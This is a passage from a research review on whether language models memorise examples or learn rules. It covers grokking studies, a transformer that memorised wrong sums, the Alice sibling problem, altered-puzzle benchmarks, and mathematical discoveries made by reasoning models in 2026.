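Differentially private training provides further evidence. It limits how much any one example can affect the model, which prevents the model from memorising individual labels. Feldman cites a study in which it lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. His theory also predicts that methods that limit memorisation will do most harm to groups with few examples in the data.

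The evidence for language is weaker. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, counts it as support. However, the 2022 study measured memorisation with influence functions, which can give badly biased results for language models. The survey also warns that memorising can lower accuracy when many labels are wrong.

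A later proof by Brown and colleagues extends the argument. As *Datamodels* (2022) describes it, for some kinds of data a model has to memorise a large part of its training set, even information irrelevant to the task, to come close to the best possible accuracy. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) reports that language models could generalise from facts they had memorised. The researchers first made the models learn the facts by rote, then fine-tuned them on what the memorised associations meant.

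### Does recall or the rule come first?

A model may memorise examples before it learns the rule, or learn the rule first. In studies of small models trained from scratch on tasks with a known rule, the order depends on the size of the model, the difficulty of the rule and the amount of data.

A model sometimes gets its training examples right long before it can solve new ones, a delay researchers call grokking. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) studied it in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The task was division with remainders. With the prime number 7, for example, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. Each model trained on half of the possible divisions for one prime.

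Song and Ye explain grokking as a race between memorising examples and learning the rule. They measured how long models of each size took to learn an equal number of random answers, which can only be memorised, and how long they took to solve 99% of new division problems. The smallest models that could do the task learned the rule without memorising first, sometimes even when they had room to store every answer. Larger models did both faster, but memorising sped up more, so beyond a certain size models memorised first and learned the rule later.

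The time needed to memorise depended mainly on *f*, the share of the model's capacity that the answers would fill:

> epochs to memorise ≈ 12.1 × e<sup>11.1*f*</sup>

A model needs about 37 epochs to memorise the answers if they would fill a tenth of its capacity, and about 3,100 if they would fill half. Across ten prime numbers, the model size at which memorising the answers and learning the rule took equally long correlated strongly (0.988) with the size at which grokking began. But grokking typically began in models about a third smaller than predicted, and this error varied with the training settings.

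Morris and colleagues describe a different trigger. Their models, trained on ordinary text, began to generalise only when there was too much of it to store. They suggest that a model without room for every example has to store what the examples have in common. Song and Ye's results indicate that a model can generalise without running out of room, at least when one compact rule covers every case.

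#### When the rule comes first

In *The two clocks and the innovation window*, Wang, Finn and Liu (2026) found that models can learn a rule before they memorise examples, the opposite order to grokking. They trained image generators on patterns of 36 black or white squares, divided into equal groups. The rule was that every group had to contain an even number of black squares. The models began to follow it reliably after about 1,000 training steps with groups of two, about 10,000 with groups of three and about 100,000 with groups of four.

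The time at which the models started to copy whole training images hardly depended on the rule but grew almost in proportion to the number of images. If the rule was hard, the models could therefore start copying before they had learned it. With groups of six, this happened with 1,024 or 2,048 training images, but the models learned the rule when they had between about 4,000 and 16,000. GPT-style models also learned the rule and began to copy at separate times.

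Even a model that followed the rule relied partly on memory. Most of its new images recombined groups it had seen in training. Only eight patterns of four squares have an even number of black ones, so a model could follow the rule for groups of four by memorising all eight. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) makes the related argument that a model can combine several memorised rare examples to handle a new case.

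For text, *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) found the same order in a model that generates passages by filling in hidden characters. The model first got better at predicting unseen text. Later it began to copy its training text, and its predictions of unseen text got worse. Stopping training early enough would have prevented most of the copying.

#### More data favours the rule

In several other experiments, more data or more varied data also helped models learn the rule. In small networks trained on arithmetic with remainders, *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) found that 41% more training data halved the time before the rule took over, while doubling the network's width shortened it by a factor of only 1.2. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports that a transformer ended up memorising when the variety of its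 training data was below a threshold. Similarly, in the knights-and-knaves experiments, models trained on 10,000 puzzles did much better on new ones than models trained on 1,000.

Repeating the training data can help a model learn the rule as well as memorise examples. In *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (2026), a small language model needed a few hundred example sentences to learn a simple rule and a few thousand to learn a more complex one. With 4,000 sentences, it learned nothing about the complex rule after four passes through the data but a good deal after ten.

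### A correct sum behind a memorised wrong answer

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) examined what happens inside a model that has both memorised answers and learned a rule. They trained a small transformer on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of them with wrong answers. For example, the training data gave 7143 as the answer to 3012 + 2473, instead of 5485. The wrong answers followed no rule, so the model could learn them only by memorising them.

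At first the model did not learn the wrong answers in its training data. By step 4,000 it was correctly adding almost all the pairs of numbers with wrong answers, although it had never seen their correct sums. After step 5,000 it began to give the wrong answers instead. By the end it had memorised nearly all of them, and it could still add new pairs of numbers almost perfectly.

The model kept computing the correct sum even after it had memorised the wrong one. Du and colleagues read a provisional first digit from the model's internal values just before the last layer. This digit matched the first digit of the correct sum in about half the cases and that of the memorised answer in about a tenth. The last layer then changed it to the memorised digit almost every time.

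A second task suggests that the model used the computation to recall memorised answers. The model learned to answer questions such as who the crush of Adam's mentor is. It has to identify the mentor to work out the answer, but not to recall a memorised wrong one. Yet when Du and colleagues erased the mentor's identity from the model's internal values, the model became less likely to give the memorised answer.

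Du and colleagues suggest that this could explain why a small change to a question so easily disrupts memorisation. When the model no longer retrieves the stored answer, it gives the one it has computed. If larger models work the same way, one that has memorised "57" for the train with 84 passengers could still answer 63 when the train leaves with 96. However, the experiments used models with only four or eight layers, and large models often give the old answer to the altered riddles and puzzles.

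## Does reasoning before answering remove the dependence on familiar wording?

The small model that Du and colleagues studied often computed the right sum internally, then gave the wrong answer it had memorised. It answered without writing out any steps. A reasoning model writes out steps first, which gives it a chance to use what the question says. In most experiments, this made models less dependent on familiar wording, but some dependence remained.

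### How written steps can help or fail

A language model chooses each token based on all the text before it, including what it has just written. When the train leaves with 96 passengers, a model that answers immediately may still give 57. If it first writes that half of 96 is 48, the natural next step is to add 15, which makes 57 unlikely. It can also check its working against the conditions in the question.

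But the reasoning steps can also come from memory. A model may recite the published working for 84 passengers. It may also copy the new details correctly but still follow the old plan, as the models in *PHANTOM RECALL* did when they chose the room of lions.

The most direct test is to run the same model with more and less reasoning, and the results are mixed. The largest model tested by Liu, Zhao and colleagues repeated old answers less often after writing out its reasoning steps, and GPT-5 made far fewer illegal chess moves with more reasoning. But more reasoning did not narrow the gap between real and invented articles in *MemoReason*.

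### Alice's brothers and sisters

*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) used a problem that many children could solve: Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too.

They wrote four variants with small numbers and tested every model on each one at least 30 times. GPT-4 was nearly always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, but nearly always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother. It answered each variant 60 times per prompt, so chance cannot explain the difference. Only GPT-4o (59%), Claude 3 Opus (51%) and GPT-4 (48%) averaged above 40% correct, and many models never gave the right answer.

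The most common wrong answer was M, which leaves out Alice. On the harder variants, models gave it more often than the right answer, so asking several times and taking the majority answer would not have helped. Telling the models to think carefully and check their work raised average scores, but the swings remained.

#### The control problems

A model might fail because it cannot handle family relations or simple addition. To test this, the researchers kept the first sentence and changed the question:

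| Question | Right answer |
| --- | --- |
| How many sisters does Alice's brother have? (original) | M + 1 |
| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | N |
| How many siblings does Alice have? | N + M |
| How many girls are there in total? | M + 1 |

Models that almost always failed the original question did well on the three control questions, and the large swings mostly disappeared. The last control is the most informative because it also requires counting Alice among the girls. The models could evidently do that when the question asked for all the girls, but often not when it asked about her brother's sisters. But the controls are easier than the original, so they don't rule out difficulty combining the steps.

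Nezhurina and colleagues describe the variants as differing only in their numbers, but two of the four also mention the sisters before the brothers. This order may contribute to the swings. Sensitivity to this order would still be a weakness, since it does not affect the answer.

The swings alone are not evidence of memorisation, because the problem was new and no variant had a well-known answer for the models to recall. GPT-4's success depended on the exact form of the question, but nothing indicates that it had seen the form it handled well.

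#### A model that may have seen the problem

Memory became a more plausible explanation after the researchers published the problem in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released the following month, solved nearly all the variants, as well as a version with Bob in place of Alice. But it did badly on a similar problem, not yet public, that describes Alice and Bob as sister and brother and asks how many brothers Alice has.

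Nezhurina and colleagues suspected that the published problem had entered the model's training data. To test whether this could produce the same pattern, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original problem mixed with ordinary instructions. Llama's accuracy rose from almost zero to nearly 100% on most variants and was also high on the version with Bob, but it still failed the problem with both children.

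This is in effect a leave-out test with one model in each condition, and it shows that exposure can produce such a pattern. It is less certain that exposure produced the pattern in Claude, because the problem had only a few weeks to reach the training data. The fine-tuned Llama had learned more than stored answers, since it still succeeded after a change of name, but this learning did not carry over to a closely related problem.

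#### Reasoning models did better but still fluctuated

For reasoning models, the researchers left out the problems that might have leaked and used three others. One replaces siblings with friends who all know each other. The other two are harder and involve cousins and circles of colleagues.

Averaged over all three, the largest conventional models stayed well below 20%. Most of the larger open reasoning models scored between 30% and 60%, and OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-preview scored above 70%. Reasoning training therefore helped a great deal. But a high score on difficult mathematics did not guarantee a high score on the problem about friends:

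| Reasoning model | MATH-500 | Problem about friends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| s1.1-32B | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 94.5% | 53.7% |
| o1-mini | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 89.1% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 92.8% | 10.7% |
| OpenThoughts3-7B | 90.0% | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 94.3% | 0.3% |

The first and last models in the table are the same size and both started from a Qwen2.5 model, but the first learned to reason from about 1,000 worked examples and the last from about 800,000. Learning to write long reasoning is therefore not the only thing that matters. A score of 0.3% also suggests one repeated mistake, such as leaving Alice out every time, more than random errors.

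Accuracy still varied widely between variants. On the problem about cousins, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B was almost always right on two variants but solved another less than 40% of the time. The largest swing was in the problem about colleagues. In it, Alice has three male and M female colleagues, Bob has two female colleagues and one male, only Matilda belongs to both circles, and the question is how many female colleagues Matilda has. The answer is again M + 1, and only M changes between variants. o3-mini was right more than 90% of the time when M was 1, but less than 10% of the time when M was 6.

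These two variants may not be equally hard, though. If Alice has only one female colleague, that colleague must be Matilda. If she has six, the solver has to realise that Matilda is one of the six and not a seventh. Mistakes may therefore be more likely with six, which would explain why o1-preview also did better when M was 1 (above 80%) than when M was 6 (below 60%).

Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge that their problems lack variety. The newest large models they tested date from January 2025.

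### Unusual versions of standard puzzles

*HardcoreLogic* (Liang, Wan and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of puzzles. It contains 5,250 altered versions of ten well-known types, including Sudoku, Minesweeper and the Tower of Hanoi. Some are larger or have vaguer clues, some have an unusual form or an extra rule, and some have no solution. In one form of Sudoku, for example, nine irregular regions replace the usual 3 × 3 blocks.

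All 21 models did worse on the altered puzzles. Liang and colleagues, who presented the study at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, reported average accuracy of about 64% on the standard puzzles and 35% on the altered ones. Models that reasoned better generally lost a smaller share of their accuracy. Kimi-K2-Instruct had the largest drop. It was the only model not trained as a reasoning model, and was instead told to reason step by step.

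Much of this 29-point drop comes from harder puzzles, so it does not measure dependence on familiar forms. To separate the causes, Liang and colleagues estimated how much each kind of change added to or subtracted from the open models' accuracy:

| Puzzle | Change | Estimated effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binario (filling a grid with 0s and 1s) | Larger grid or more empty cells | −74 points |
| Sudoku | Larger grid or more empty cells | −39 points |
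| Sudoku | Irregular regions, or letters for digits | −23 points |
| Sudoku | An extra rule, such as no repeats on the diagonals | −14 points |
| Minesweeper | Letters for digits | −0.1 points |
| Minesweeper | Clues count clusters of mines, not single mines | −30 points |
| Tower of Hanoi | Random start, different target peg or new order of disk sizes | −23 points |

Replacing digits with letters changes only the look of a puzzle, not its logic. This made almost no difference to the models' performance in Minesweeper and little in Sudoku. If the models had depended heavily on the usual look of these puzzles, the change should have lowered their performance more.

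Irregular regions mattered much more. Among puzzles with a single change, the estimated effect was 52 points. A model that always assumes square blocks would fail these puzzles, but the prompt included an explicit warning that the regions were not square. The models also had to work out the regions from outlines drawn in text characters, extra work that a standard Sudoku hardly requires.

The cluster rule in Minesweeper is better evidence that models have trouble with unfamiliar rules. If three mines next to a square all touch one another, the clue is 1 instead of 3. A standard solving program needed fewer decisions for these puzzles than for ordinary ones, yet the models' accuracy fell by 30 points. The number of decisions doesn't capture all of the difficulty, however, because a solver also has to check which mines touch one another whenever it uses a clue.

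#### Two kinds of failure

Liang and colleagues describe two ways familiarity can mislead a model. The model may treat the problem as the standard puzzle and misinterpret or ignore the new rule. Or it may interpret the rule correctly but still use the standard strategy, which no longer works.

The researchers sorted 50 errors from each of four models to see how common these failures were. The two kinds together made up 18% of the errors for gpt-oss-120b, 24% for Qwen3-235B and 4% for MiniMax-M1. For Kimi-K2-Instruct, the paper's chart gives 36%, but its text gives roughly half. Both kinds were more common on altered puzzles than on standard ones, as we would expect if the models depended on familiar forms.

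But most errors were of other kinds. The most common error for three of the four models was stating something false partway through the reasoning, such as a clue that was not in the puzzle. The two stronger models also often tried to search through too many possibilities. Reasoning was limited to about 32,000 tokens, which may explain some failures on larger puzzles. The percentages are rough because three language models classified the errors and agreed only moderately.

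### Tests of models from 2026

Three tests from 2026 that include GPT-5.4 give very different impressions of it. In the riddle experiment by Fascendini and colleagues, it solved only 43% of the altered riddles, but it ran without a thinking mode, so the result is only a baseline for reasoning models.

GPT-5.4, with reasoning set to its highest level, did far better on similar questions in *Historical run · GPT vs Opus · May 2026* (2026), one person's benchmark of 94 short altered riddles and trick questions. The benchmark also tested GPT-5.5 at three reasoning settings, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every run scored 92 or 93 out of 94, and each question was answered correctly in at least one run.

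The comparison suggests that reasoning can prevent most mistakes of this kind, but the two tests used different questions, and the set of 94 also covers social cues and physical common sense. A direct test would give one model the same altered riddles with and without reasoning.

Reasoning was a disadvantage in the third test. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.4 was about equally accurate with and without thinking when the text was clean. When the prompt contained typing errors, the thinking version's accuracy fell by 14.7 points, the largest drop of any leading model or setting in the study. The paper concludes that reasoning amplifies the effect of such errors. However, typing errors are a poor test of memorisation because they make any question harder to read, including one the model has never seen.

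No published test of altered puzzles appears to cover the models released since July 2026, so the gaps that remain in the newest reasoning models are unknown.

### New mathematics and failed riddles

Reasoning systems also produced results in 2026 that no one had found before. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, states that if a map uses polynomials to turn one point into another, and a quantity called its Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then other polynomials can reverse the map. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

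The model could not have recited the counterexample, because nobody had found it before. It may have used memorised techniques, as mathematicians do, but it had to combine them in a new way. Failures on altered riddles therefore do not show that language models only recite, though a model that can find a new counterexample may still misread a familiar-looking riddle.

Both can be true partly because a model has stored an answer to a famous riddle, which competes with whatever it works out, while an unsolved problem has no known solution to recall. Memory is therefore most likely to mislead a model on the questions it has seen most often, even if they are easy. The model that Du and colleagues trained behaved this way on a small scale.

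Discoveries and perturbation tests also count success differently. A mathematical discovery needs only one successful attempt, if someone can check the result. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. A perturbation test averages over all attempts, so the same model would score 5%.

OpenAI's mathematical results from October 2026 illustrate the difference. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that an unreleased model had solved or made progress on 372 problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. A success rate of about 9% is remarkable on open problems but would be very poor on riddles.

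The evidence so far on altered riddles and on new mathematics comes from different models. Fascendini and colleagues did not test Fable, and none of the nine models they did test found the counterexample. The models now producing new mathematics may therefore rarely fail altered riddles when they reason first.
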